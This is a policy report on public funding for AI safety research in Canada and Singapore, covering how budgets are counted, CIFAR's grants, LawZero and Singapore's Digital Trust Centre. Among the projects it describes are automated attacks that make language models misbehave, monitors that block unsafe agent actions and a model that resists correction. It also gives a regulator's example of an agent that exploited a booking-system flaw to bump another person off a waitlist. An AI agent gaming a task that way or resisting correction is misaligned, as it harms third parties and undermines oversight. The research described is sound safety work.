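# Government funding for AI safety research in Canada, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, China, India and Australia

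## What counts as public funding for AI safety research

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Some of it is practical, such as testing whether a chatbot will help a user make a weapon, and some is closer to mathematics, such as theory about how people could keep control of a system more capable than they are. The companies that build AI do a good deal of this research. Governments fund some of it through universities, national laboratories and, since late 2023, AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that evaluate advanced AI systems and do or commission research on their risks. The programmes of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union are the most familiar, but Canada, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, China, India and Australia also fund AI safety research, in quite different ways.

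Any funding total for one of these countries depends on the stage at which money is counted, since a government can announce 50 million and pay out 3 million by the end of the first year. It also depends on which research counts as safety research, which is harder to decide.

### From the budget to the research team

Public money goes through several steps before a researcher can spend it. A ministry requests it, the cabinet and the finance ministry decide on the request, and parliament approves a budget. New programmes may need further approvals. According to material the Government of Canada (2024) prepared for a parliamentary committee, a Canadian department first seeks policy authority through a Memorandum to Cabinet, then asks the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees spending, to approve the programme's terms. The department may then give the money to an agency that distributes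 it, such as a research council. The agency publishes a call for applications, reviewers choose among them, and the agency signs an agreement with the winner's host institution, the university or institute that legally receives the money and employs the project's leader.

The *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the standard rulebook for research statistics from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), divides government budgeting into seven stages: early forecasts, ministries' requests, the government's proposal to parliament, the budget as parliament first votes it, the final budget with any extra votes during the year, obligations, and expenditure. Three stages are enough for comparing countries: commitments, which are what a government pledges; awards, which are what it has promised to named projects; and spending, which is what it has paid out.

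The distinction between the last two is legal. Under the *Budget Glossary* (2005) of GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, an agency incurs an obligation when it "signs a contract, awards a grant" or does something else that requires the government to pay, and an outlay is the cheque, cash or electronic transfer that settles the obligation. The OECD describes obligations as money "actually committed during the year", so what an accountant calls a commitment is often an award in the sense used above.

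In a hypothetical programme, a government announces a five-year plan for AI safety research. In the first year, parliament votes some of the money in the initial budget and adds more in a supplementary budget, which provides extra, usually one-off funding during the fiscal year. The science ministry passes all of it to a research council, which signs six three-year grants of 1.5 million each and pays every team a first instalment of half a million.

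| What happens | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Government announces the five-year plan | 50 million | Commitment |
| Parliament votes the initial budget | 8 million | Commitment |
| Parliament votes a supplementary budget | 2 million | Commitment |
| Council signs six grants | 9 million | Award |
| Council pays the first instalments | 3 million | Spending |

A newspaper could defensibly report the country's funding for AI safety in that year as 50, 10, 9 or 3 million, but adding these figures together would be wrong. The ministry's 10 million and the council's 9 million are largely the same money recorded by two bodies, so a total of 19 million counts most of it twice. The OECD warns compilers of statistics about this kind of double counting when funds move between agencies.

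Official statistics tend to use the measures in the upper rows of the table. The OECD suggests basing preliminary figures on the initial budget and final figures on the final budget, and advises against using obligations or payments. Figures based on budgets are available early, but they include money that parliament approves and nobody spends. The OECD manual sorts research budgets into fourteen purposes, such as health, energy and defence, but none of them is AI or AI safety. Anyone who wants a figure for either has to build it from budget lines, calls for proposals and award notices.

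In its October 2026 budget, the British government promised its AI Security Institute an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This money is at the earliest stage, and some of it may never be awarded to anyone, because an institute can also spend its money on its own staff.

### Grants, contracts and staff budgets

The OECD counts both grants and research contracts as public research funding, and this report follows its definitions of them. In a grant, the government transfers money for research without asking for significant rights over the results, although the agreement may set milestones and let the funder reclaim the money if the team misses them. In a research contract, the government buys a research service and may get legal rights over the results.

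Canada's federal rules distinguish grants from contributions. Under the Government of Canada's *Transfer payments*, a grant goes to a recipient who meets criteria fixed in advance, who does not have to account for the money and whom the department does not normally audit. A contribution has performance conditions, and the recipient must account for the money and accept audits. Many awards that researchers call grants could be contributions under these rules. Under an older Government of Canada procurement guide, a department should not use a grant or contribution if it expects to use the results itself. By this logic, a ministry that wants a team to build a test it will then run on new AI models should buy the test under a contract.

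A government can also hire researchers itself instead of funding an outside team. A government institute's own budget then covers salaries, computers and premises, without a call for proposals or an award announcement. Under the Government of Canada's *Tri-agency policy on the use of funds for federal government employees*, transfer payments for outside recipients may not fund the federal government.

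Staff budgets don't appear in award notices, so a count built from awards will put a country with a large in-house institute near zero. Counting an institute's gross budget can overstate government funding, because it may include income from outside clients. In an OECD example, a public institute has a budget of 10 million, of which 3 million comes from contract research for others. Only 7 million counts as government funding, since the rest is already in the clients' budgets.

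Who chooses the research questions also tends to vary with the form of funding. Grants usually fund investigator-led research, in which applicants propose the questions and a panel picks among them. Contracts and staff budgets usually fund government-directed research, in which a ministry or agency sets the questions for public laboratories or contractors. But a ministry can write a grant call so narrowly that applicants have little left to decide.

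### Safety, security and trustworthy AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. It defines a system as secure if it can resist technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of its source code. On these definitions, research on protecting AI systems from interference counts as security research rather than safety research.

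Politicians use "AI security" differently. When the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. These are harms that people do with AI, which Bengio and colleagues would class as safety. Kyle also wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Meyer (2025) reported that it had previously focused partly on bias and misinformation. According to Kyle, the wider department still had a separate programme on bias. Counting only the institute would therefore make government work on bias seem to have stopped when it had continued in the department.

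Trustworthy AI is the widest of the three labels. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: it is reliable, safe, secure and resilient, transparent and accountable, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair. NIST defines safety narrowly, as not endangering human life, health, property or the environment. A government could therefore fund a large "trustworthy AI" programme that covers only privacy.

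The labels for this work also change. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the international network of safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 but kept the testing of advanced AI as its subject. A search of award notices for "AI safety" would now miss a fair amount of relevant work.

### A narrow count and a broad count

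The narrow count takes in four kinds of research:

- alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend;
- dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or help with biological weapons;
- loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it;
- evaluation of advanced models, meaning tests for dangerous abilities, failures or unwanted behaviour.

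The broad count adds bias, privacy, deepfakes (AI-made audio or video of people doing or saying things they never did) and reliability.

The case for the narrow count is partly administrative. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, argue that existing agencies can handle most effects of AI in their own sectors, but the most advanced models change so quickly that governments need a dedicated body to keep up. A narrow figure is also harder to inflate. Almost any project on AI in hospitals or banks has some component about accuracy or fairness, and a ministry with a safety pledge to meet has an incentive to count such projects as safety research.

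Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They say that many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat safety as a matter of catastrophic risk from future systems and push work on bias or privacy to the margins. In their view, where the boundary is drawn affects research priorities and who gets to advise governments as an expert. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed papers, also supports a broad definition. It finds that published research covers a wide range of risks across the whole life of an AI system, well beyond threats to human existence.

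Harding and Kirk-Giannini arguably have the better argument about what "safety" should mean, but their definition works well for setting priorities and poorly for measuring budgets.

It also includes economic harm, the environmental impact of training and the concentration of private power, all of which the broad count leaves out. The scope used by Bengio and colleagues is somewhere between the two. Their 2026 edition dropped bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered, but it still has chapters on AI-generated content and reliability.

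Sorting papers into safety and ethics raises the same problem as sorting grants. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) selects 6,442 papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, with a language model as a second filter. Each paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that are safety terms. A paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scores 0.75 and counts as mixed, while only a score of exactly 1 counts as "pure" safety. The method is transparent and easy to repeat, but it measures vocabulary. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers 69,290 conference papers, examines whether researchers describe harm to people in the language of safety or of ethics. Grant applicants have an even stronger reason than paper authors to adopt the wording of a funding call.

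Three invented projects show where the two counts strain.

Suppose a university team receives 1 million to build a detector for deepfake videos of politicians. The broad count includes this project, but the narrow count does not, because the team neither tests an advanced model nor changes how one behaves. A detector for deepfakes used in fraud would also fall outside the narrow count, though it would fit Kyle's description of AI security.

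A public laboratory might receive 2 million to train a language model to follow long instructions faithfully and to stop when a user tells it to. This appears to be alignment research, so both counts should include it, but it would also make the model a better product. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) acknowledges that safety research is hard to tell from capability research and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. The OECD's rule for classifying budgets goes by the funder's primary objective. Under that rule, the project counts if the money comes from a safety programme but not if it comes from a fund for industrial competitiveness. The rule is workable, though it lets governments raise their safety totals by relabelling programmes.

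For example, a ministry might pay 3 million for tests of a chatbot in the national language, with 2 million to test whether it will explain how to make a weapon and 1 million to test whether it works less well for speakers of a minority dialect. The broad count includes all 3 million. The narrow count includes only the 2 million if the ministry publishes the split, and otherwise includes the whole contract under the primary-objective rule.

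The projects cost 6 million in total. The broad count includes all of it, or 4 million if the instruction-following project is treated as product development. The narrow count ranges from 2 to 5 million.

Some funding with "AI" and "security" in its description belongs in neither count. The British package of October 2026, for example, also included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hürriyet Daily News describes as using AI for detection. On that description, the lab uses AI against other dangers and does not study the dangers of AI.

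### How AI safety institutes spread

The UK government set up the first AI safety institute. It announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI. Their main activity was testing models, and they had no power to regulate.

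After the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments were expected to adopt the model. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), participants backed efforts to create or expand safety institutes and research programmes. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) lists Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore among its supporters, but not China or India.

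Governments did not always set up AI safety institutes and fund them at the same time. Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, which already had setup funding from 2022. South Korea's president announced a national institute at the summit while officials were still working out its budget, according to Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. Canada's government promised C$50 million in April 2024 and announced its institute that November, according to the OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026). The Canadian institute shares the abbreviation CAISI with its US counterpart, so the country's name is needed to tell them apart.

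## Canada: grants awarded by an independent research body

The Canadian government funds its main AI safety research grants by giving a lump sum to a research organisation outside government. Ministers set the purpose and the total, and the organisation writes the calls, reviews the applications and signs the awards. This arm's-length arrangement leaves the choice of projects to people who know the field, and makes it harder for a minister to favour a particular laboratory or drop a team whose findings are unwelcome. It also puts another organisation between the budget and the researcher, and the money has moved through it slowly.

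### Two streams of research money

The C$50 million that the government promised in April 2024 covers five years, according to *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister responsible for AI from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the country's industry ministry. The ministry houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute and has an office for its policy and international work. Research funding is divided into two streams.

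The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research-funding charity supported by governments, foundations, companies and individual donors, runs the first stream, which is investigator-led. The stream's share is C$27 million, as Brooks reported in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). CIFAR receives the money under a contribution agreement, but the sum still counts as a commitment because no research team has a claim on any of it until CIFAR makes an award.

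The National Research Council, the federal government's own research organisation, runs the second, government-directed stream. The department used a memorandum of understanding for this stream, presumably because Canadian transfer payments are for recipients outside the federal government. By late 2025 the institute had started 13 projects this way, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents and benchmarks for AI models. Subtracting C$27 million from C$50 million leaves C$23 million for these projects, the department's office and the institute's other work. The briefing gives no amounts for the 13 projects.

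CIFAR's independence has some limits. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a health law scholar at the Université de Montréal, co-direct its programme. According to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025), nine other people joined them on a Research Council in February 2025, including at least one from the National Research Council. A government laboratory is therefore represented in the independent stream. Applicants to a later call also had to explain how their project served the institute's priority research areas.

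The small size of the field creates another overlap. Canada has three national AI institutes: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. All three have people on the Research Council, and their researchers are also the most likely applicants. All ten teams funded in the first round included someone from one of the institutes. CIFAR also uses external reviewers, at least in its later call, but a Canadian panel with no ties to the institutes would probably lack enough expertise.

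### The first Catalyst grants

CIFAR's smaller awards are Catalyst grants, which the department describes as funding for high-risk, high-reward ideas. The first call closed on 27 February 2025, and CIFAR announced ten winners in June. Each received C$100,000 for one year, with support for up to two postdoctoral researchers, according to Brooks's *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (2025). That probably covers one or two junior salaries and little else.

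The ten projects vary a good deal. Gauthier Gidel at Mila is adapting attacks first developed against image-recognition systems to search automatically for ways to make a language model misbehave. Developers could then test their models against these attacks and train them to resist. Gillian Hadfield of the Vector Institute has AI agents debate one another to measure and improve how well they reason about social norms. This approach to alignment starts from the fact that people disagree about values and have built institutions to handle the disagreement.

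Other grants deal with particular uses of AI. Alán Aspuru-Guzik is designing a safety system for chemistry laboratories that run themselves. It has a physical recorder like an aircraft's black box, AI agents that watch over the experiments, and a digital copy of the laboratory for monitoring conditions. Mijung Park works on removing problematic training data from image-generating models, so that they do not memorise private details or produce sexual content. CIPHER, a project at the University of Alberta and the University of Regina, combines AI with human experts to detect foreign interference campaigns. Its team plans to give the tool to civil society groups.

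### Solution Networks

The larger grants go to Solution Networks, teams from several disciplines that must each build something people can use. CIFAR funded its first two AI safety networks in November 2025, giving each C$700,000 over two years, according to Brooks's *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (2025).

One network works on two problems in the courts: images and videos forged with AI and presented as evidence, and legal filings in which a chatbot has made things up. Courts can't always afford an expert for each doubtful exhibit, so the team is building a free, open-source tool that judges, court staff and people without lawyers could use to flag suspicious material. Maura Grossman, one of the network's two directors, wants a tool that "knows when it's not sure about its output". This matters because a detector that gives a wrong answer with high confidence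 could help to send someone to prison.

The other network works on Nigerian Pidgin English, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models trained mainly on standard English often misclassify Pidgin as toxic or offensive, so platforms that use them to moderate posts may censor Pidgin speakers. The team is writing the first bias and safety benchmarks for Pidgin, and volunteers in Nigeria are helping to check the data. The International Development Research Centre, another Canadian public funder, paid part of the cost, so only part of the C$1.4 million for the two networks came from CIFAR's C$27 million.

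In 2026 CIFAR opened a call for up to three more networks, on synthetic content and on AI safety in the Global South. Expressions of interest were due on 21 April, according to Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026). CIFAR excluded proposals that offered only technical solutions and those that mainly aimed to advance knowledge in a field.

### Catalyst projects in the social sciences

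CIFAR's second Catalyst round, described in *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), sought projects led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. A team could request up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years, which is less per year than in the first round but up to C$40,000 more in total. The lead researcher needed a faculty post at a Canadian university. Potential societal impact made up 35 per cent of the score and originality 25 per cent, with the rest based on the applicants' research record, the project's feasibility and the mix of disciplines. Teams could spend at most 20 per cent of their budget on computing, or up to C$14,000 a year.

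CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects but funded eight, which it announced on 28 March 2026 at a total cost of "over $1M" (Davidson, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, 2026). Eight grants of the maximum size would total C$1.12 million, so most teams must have received close to the full amount.

Several of the eight projects are about AI and politics. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik at the University of Toronto are surveying a representative sample of voters in several waves to find out whether people who talk to the same chatbot repeatedly become easier to persuade than people who talk to it once. Seth Wynes and Sam Johnson at the University of Waterloo are testing whether a second AI system can spot and counter biased advice during a public consultation. Another Waterloo team is trying to let communities steer a model's behaviour using ideas from voting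 theory, including quadratic voting. In quadratic voting, each extra vote on the same issue uses up more of a voter's credits than the last, so people can express how strongly they care as well as what they prefer.

The remaining projects include work on Indigenous governance of AI and the certification of AI systems for professional work. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, is studying what he calls performative empathy, meaning displays of concern by a chatbot that lead patients to trust it too much. The project description connects this to "deceptive alignment", a term safety researchers normally use for a model that behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. A keyword search would group the study with technical alignment research, although its subject and methods are quite different.

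### The pace of awards

CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, according to Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026). This matches the announced ten grants of C$100,000 and two of C$700,000, and is about 9 per cent of the C$27 million. Spending in 2025 must have been lower, because the networks run until late 2027, although Davidson describes the money as "deployed".

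In February 2026 CIFAR awarded C$165,000 each, for one year, to four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (Brooks, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, 2026). The awards up to March 2026, including the second Catalyst round, were as follows.

| Date | Instrument | Projects | Each | Total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst grants | 10 | C$100,000 | C$1.0 million | C$1.0 million |
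| November 2025 | Solution Networks | 2 | C$700,000 | C$1.4 million | C$2.4 million |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project | 4 | C$165,000 | C$0.66 million | C$3.1 million |
| March 2026 | Second Catalyst round | 8 | Up to C$140,000 | Just over C$1 million | About C$4.1 million |

The 24 projects account for about 15 per cent of the C$27 million, or 18 per cent if CIFAR extends all four alignment grants for a second year. If the C$27 million covers the same five years as the institute's budget, awarding it evenly would mean C$5.4 million a year, and CIFAR awarded less than half of that in 2025.

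Part of the reason is that the programme started late. The government launched the institute in November 2024, CIFAR had no full Research Council until February 2025, and the first winners came in June, 14 months after the budget. The late start explains the low figure for 2025 fairly well, but it doesn't explain why only about C$1.7 million was added in the first three months of 2026, when everything was in place.

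The size of the grants probably matters more. To award the remaining C$23 million or so, CIFAR would need to fund about 33 more Solution Networks or more than 160 Catalyst projects of the second kind. It seems to have enough good applicants, at least for small grants, since it funded eight projects in a round planned for six. If the five years end in March 2029, a two-year network has to start by March 2027 to finish in time.

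The 15 per cent is a reliable figure for competitive project grants but a poor measure of how much of the C$27 million CIFAR has used. Davidson's list of the programme's work in 2025 includes Mila's AI Safety Studio, which studies the risks of companion chatbots, and a Vector Institute study of 11 leading AI models. Neither is among the 12 projects that CIFAR announced. Amii also spent the year building a five-person safety team, which Lefaivre Škopac (2026), in *Amii Trust & Safety*, presents as part of Amii's collaboration with the CIFAR programme. If CIFAR's contribution pays for this kind of work at the national institutes, a good part of the money could be in use without appearing in an award notice. CIFAR also has its own running costs, such as an annual meeting and help with recruiting postdoctoral researchers.

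### Known risks and existential risk

At a CIFAR webinar in early 2025, the co-directors said that the programme would focus at first on known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and bias, and would leave aside the longer-term risk that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to Lowey. Hemmadi (2025) likewise described a plan for year-long projects on identifying AI-generated content, training models on machine-made data, and privacy in health care. CIFAR had advertised a broader scope on its early programme page, where it promised work on "both short- and long-term risks" of the most advanced systems.

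There is a reasonable case for the narrower choice of funding research on known harms. These harms have victims and data, so a team with C$100,000 can make progress on them in a year. The co-directors also argued that safety helps adoption, since people won't use AI they believe is unsafe. But Araujo and colleagues argue that existing agencies can deal with most effects of AI in their own sectors. A justice ministry could pay for a tool that detects fake evidence, and a development agency did pay for part of the Pidgin project. Hardly any other public body in Canada has a reason to fund research on keeping control of very capable systems, so a small safety budget might do more good if spent on that research.

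CIFAR never kept strictly to its early choice. The first Catalyst round already included Hadfield's alignment project, Sheila McIlraith's project on rules that constrain AI agents, and a project by Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who founded Mila, on a system that would monitor agents and stop unsafe actions. The October 2025 call listed alignment among the institute's priorities, and the four Alignment Project grants followed. Linglong Kong's grant is the closest to the longer-term worry, as it funds research on whether corrective training can reliably fix a model that resists correction. Bei Jiang's project aims to estimate the rate of failures too rare for ordinary testing to find, which is as useful for today's chatbots as for any future system.

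The three early grants, the four Alignment Project grants and the Waterloo project on voting theory total roughly C$1.1 million for alignment and control, about a quarter of the C$4.1 million. The two Solution Networks alone cost more than that, so most of the money followed the co-directors' preference. More than half of the alignment funding came through a fund led by another government's institute. Without that fund, the share would have been closer to an eighth.

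### The second C$50 million

In June 2026, the government promised another C$50 million to expand the institute in its new *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The money is for tracking new risks, advancing technical research and evaluating AI models openly, with no share set aside for grants. The institute could track risks and evaluate models with its own staff, so only the technical research would obviously suit outside teams, and the National Research Council could do some of that too. If the government repeated the 2024 split, CIFAR would get another C$27 million.

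CIFAR might not need more money soon. Going by the announced awards, most of its first C$27 million had yet to reach any named project when the government made the new pledge. The institute's capacity for evaluation looks like the more urgent problem, and recent work suggests the same. The institute published guidance in July 2026 on what evaluators should disclose about their tests, and in October Canada and the UK agreed to exchange information on evaluation methods and explore joint tests. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) mentions no new grant money.

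Canadian technology leaders had mixed reactions to the strategy, as McLauchlan reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (2026), while the national institutes, which stood to gain from it, were more positive. The strategy also promises about 70 more publicly funded AI research posts and C$130 million for turning research into businesses. It provides the same amount of new money for safety as for a fund to help artists and other creators use AI, although the government cites a finding that half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity.

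A more basic complaint is about the strategy's reason for safety work. The government describes trust as the foundation of wide adoption, much as the co-directors did in 2025. That is a strong argument for preventing faulty medical software or deepfake fraud, which put people off using AI. It is weaker for dangers that most users never notice, such as a model that helps with weapons or escapes its developer's control, because people could keep happily using AI until something went badly wrong.

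### A much larger award outside the programme

Three months after the strategy, Canada made a far bigger promise to a single organisation, LawZero. Bengio launched the non-profit in June 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would monitor other AI systems and block dangerous actions. On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany announced a commitment of up to C$300 million to it (LawZero, 2026). Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026).

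LawZero plans to use the money to hire researchers, open a Berlin office and set up its own computing infrastructure with two Canadian data centre companies (Riehl 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The CIFAR grants are least able to provide computing. Papernot said in 2025 that even the government's C$2 billion for AI computing was "really just keeping us afloat", and a Catalyst team cannot train a large model with its C$14,000 a year for computing. If safety research has to work with models near the frontier, that is a good reason to prefer one large project to 24 small ones.

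The government also chose LawZero differently. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reported that the federal government had decided to support LawZero when it could not yet say how much it was asking for. In the CIFAR programme, applicants submit a detailed budget, and reviewers score it against published criteria before any funding is promised. Bengio has used both routes. His Catalyst grant of June 2025, for a monitoring system with much the same aim as Scientist AI, was worth C$100,000, while Canada has promised LawZero up to C$150 million.

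The Canadian government has pledged C$250 million since 2024: C$50 million for the institute at its launch, C$50 million to expand it, and C$150 million for LawZero. The arm's-length programme accounts for C$27 million of that, or about 11 per cent, but its share would be higher if CIFAR receives part of the expansion money.

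## Singapore: a national research centre hosted by a university

Singapore pays for its AI safety institute through a grant to a university. In this hosted-centre model, a government picks a university to set up a national centre in a field, and the university employs the staff. The centre does its own research and can also pass part of the money to teams elsewhere. A government can use such a centre to respond quickly when a new subject becomes urgent, because the people, offices and grant rules already exist. Singapore did this in 2024, when it designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) as its AI safety institute. But the government had created the centre for research on privacy and data sharing, and by then the centre had already run its largest grant call.

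### A grant for privacy technology

In 2021 Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of digital policy, promised S$50 million over five years to build trust in the digital economy. A year later she named NTU as host of the Digital Trust Centre, which would receive the money, according to an account published by EDB, the government's economic development agency. The funding comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital and media industries, and the National Research Foundation, which publishes the state's five-year research plans. The grant started on 1 October 2022, according to the centre.

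At the time, "trust technology" mostly meant ways to use data without exposing it and ways to prove an identity online. Federated learning, a typical example, lets several hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. The centre had four research areas: analysis of private data, digital identity, secure computing, and "trusted accreditation", which covered methods for testing and auditing products. Research on whether an AI system behaves as it should came under accreditation.

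The S$50 million also covers much more than research grants. The centre employs engineers who work with companies, runs a computing environment where firms can try out privacy tools, and pays for PhD scholarships. IMDA set it a target of training 100 research and development specialists. Any estimate of the centre's safety funding therefore has to start from its grants to named projects and add an unknown amount for its own staff.

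### Two calls and seventeen projects

The first call opened in June 2023. The Digital Trust Centre's *Research Grant Call* offered universities and public research institutes in Singapore up to S$2 million per project, including overheads, for up to three years. Applicants had to explain what was new about their research, how industry might use it and why it mattered to Singapore. Most of the suggested topics were about encryption, private data or blockchain identity. Under the topic of accreditation, the centre asked for tests for hallucination (made-up answers), unfair bias, decisions that nobody can explain, and fragility under attack or unusual conditions in AI models. It did not ask for tests of dangerous abilities or loss of control.

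The Digital Trust Centre had its new role by the time its second call, the *Innovation Grant Call*, opened in June 2024. The call had a "Safe AI" category, which the 2023 call lacked, for the risks that the most advanced systems pose to society and public safety. Its examples included value alignment, harmful content, disinformation and copyright, though few safety researchers would call copyright a frontier risk.

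The funding terms suited other kinds of work better. Each team could get up to S$1 million for only 12 months and needed a company as a partner. The grant covered only the university's or institute's costs, and the company had to contribute staff. The company could also contribute cash, and the amount determined who owned the resulting intellectual property.

The Digital Trust Centre's *Grant Calls* lists 17 winning projects in groups of nine and eight, which appear to match the two calls. The Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), a government research agency, hosts six, NTU five, the National University of Singapore (NUS) four and Singapore Management University two. Twelve of the 17 projects went to institutions other than NTU, although a host university that also hands out the money could easily favour its own staff.

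Only two of the eight projects in the second group are clearly about the safety of AI models. NUS is working on a blockchain-based system that lets several parties evaluate an AI model, and Singapore Management University is using causal analysis to build safeguards for large models. The other six include a privacy-protecting system for choosing patients for immunotherapy, incident monitoring in preschools and a forecast of ships' fuel use. The new wording seems to have had little effect on the awards. The company requirement is a likely reason, since many firms have a problem with sharing data but few in Singapore would lend staff to a one-year project on value alignment.

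### Old projects under a new mandate

The new Singapore AI Safety Institute also took over research that the centre had already chosen. It counts six of the nine projects from the first group as relevant to its work and labels each by its contribution. Some of the labels fit naturally. For example, one NTU team is evaluating diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, for unfair or toxic output. The institute labels this red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

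Other matches are weak. Verifiable computation lets someone check that an untrusted computer did a calculation correctly, but the institute labels that project "Enhance LLM", meaning that it improves large language models. A project on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards, has a label about disinformation and hallucination. The three projects that the institute left out deal with health data, digital identity and federated learning, where a link would be hard to find even on a generous reading.

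The institute's own research agenda is closer to its title. It includes filters for harmful content, the use of one language model to attack another, watermarks that identify AI-generated material, and automated safety tests for generative AI. Another topic, fine-tuning language models to give them specialist knowledge, would mostly make them more useful. None of the six topics deals directly with loss of control or with abilities such as helping someone make a weapon.

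The hosted model does give the institute a direct way to influence government practice. In October 2026 IMDA published a guide to testing AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks for people. The guide drew on the institute's work and a testing programme with industry, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). It recommends examining everything an agent does during a task as well as its final output. IMDA's chief executive gave the example of an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove someone else from a waiting list. A test that checked only whether the agent got its user a place would have counted this as a success.

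### How much of the grant meets the narrow count

The centre names its projects and their hosts but not the grant amounts, so the best guide to spending is the funding limit in each of the two calls. Nine projects at S$2 million each and eight at S$1 million each would cost at most S$26 million, just over half of the S$50 million.

The diffusion-model project belongs in the narrow count because it evaluates advanced models, and the two safety projects from the second group fit reasonably well. Together they could have received up to S$4 million. Another NTU project, which aims to make generative AI more robust and less prone to hallucination, is closer to reliability than to safety, but including it would raise the total to as much as S$6 million. If every team received the maximum, the narrow count covers roughly 15 to 23 per cent of the project money and 8 to 12 per cent of the whole grant.

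The broad count also includes A*STAR's projects on fairness and reinforcement learning, an NUS project on evaluating explanations of AI decisions, and three projects that train models on private data without pooling it. That makes ten projects and up to S$16 million. The count excludes the other seven projects, on subjects such as digital tokens and identity, because they protect people's data or money but have little to do with harm from AI.

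These figures leave out the institute's staff, whose work probably fits the narrow count better than most of the grants do. They develop evaluation methods and take part in the joint testing Singapore leads with other countries' institutes. If the institute used, say, S$2 million a year of the grant from mid-2024 until the money runs out, that would add about S$6.5 million and more than double the lower estimate. The true figure could be much higher or lower, as the centre does not give the institute a separate budget.

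### AI Singapore's grants

AI Singapore, a national programme for AI research and adoption, also funds relevant projects. Its largest awards for such work came through the Robust AI Grand Challenge, which it launched in December 2022 with a directorate of the defence ministry and DSO National Laboratories, the defence research organisation. The challenge concerned self-driving vehicles, whose vision systems can make mistakes if someone tampers with what the cameras see, for instance by putting a specially designed sticker on a road sign. Teams had to design a vision system that recovers at least 80 per cent of its original accuracy after such an attack.

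AI Singapore (2023) announced in July that three of the seven teams that applied had won up to S$4 million each for three years. Rui Tan's team at NTU keeps changing the AI models in the vehicle so that an attacker has no fixed target. Shuzhi Sam Ge's team at NUS is building a neural network that adjusts itself in real time to counter an attack. Yang Liu, also at NTU, leads work on generating realistic road scenes containing many kinds of attack, to develop defences.

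The S$20 million often reported for this announcement includes two projects on discovering new materials, which are unrelated to safety. The Robust AI share is at most S$12 million. It belongs only in the broad count because the projects protect AI systems from interference, which is security research as Bengio and colleagues use the term. The most successful teams could get up to S$5 million more over two years to adapt their work for civilian and military use, with the decision due near the end of the first stage, around mid-2026.

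| Call | Projects start | Projects | Limit per project | Maximum total | Of which narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust AI Grand Challenge | July 2023 | 3 | S$4 million | S$12 million | None |
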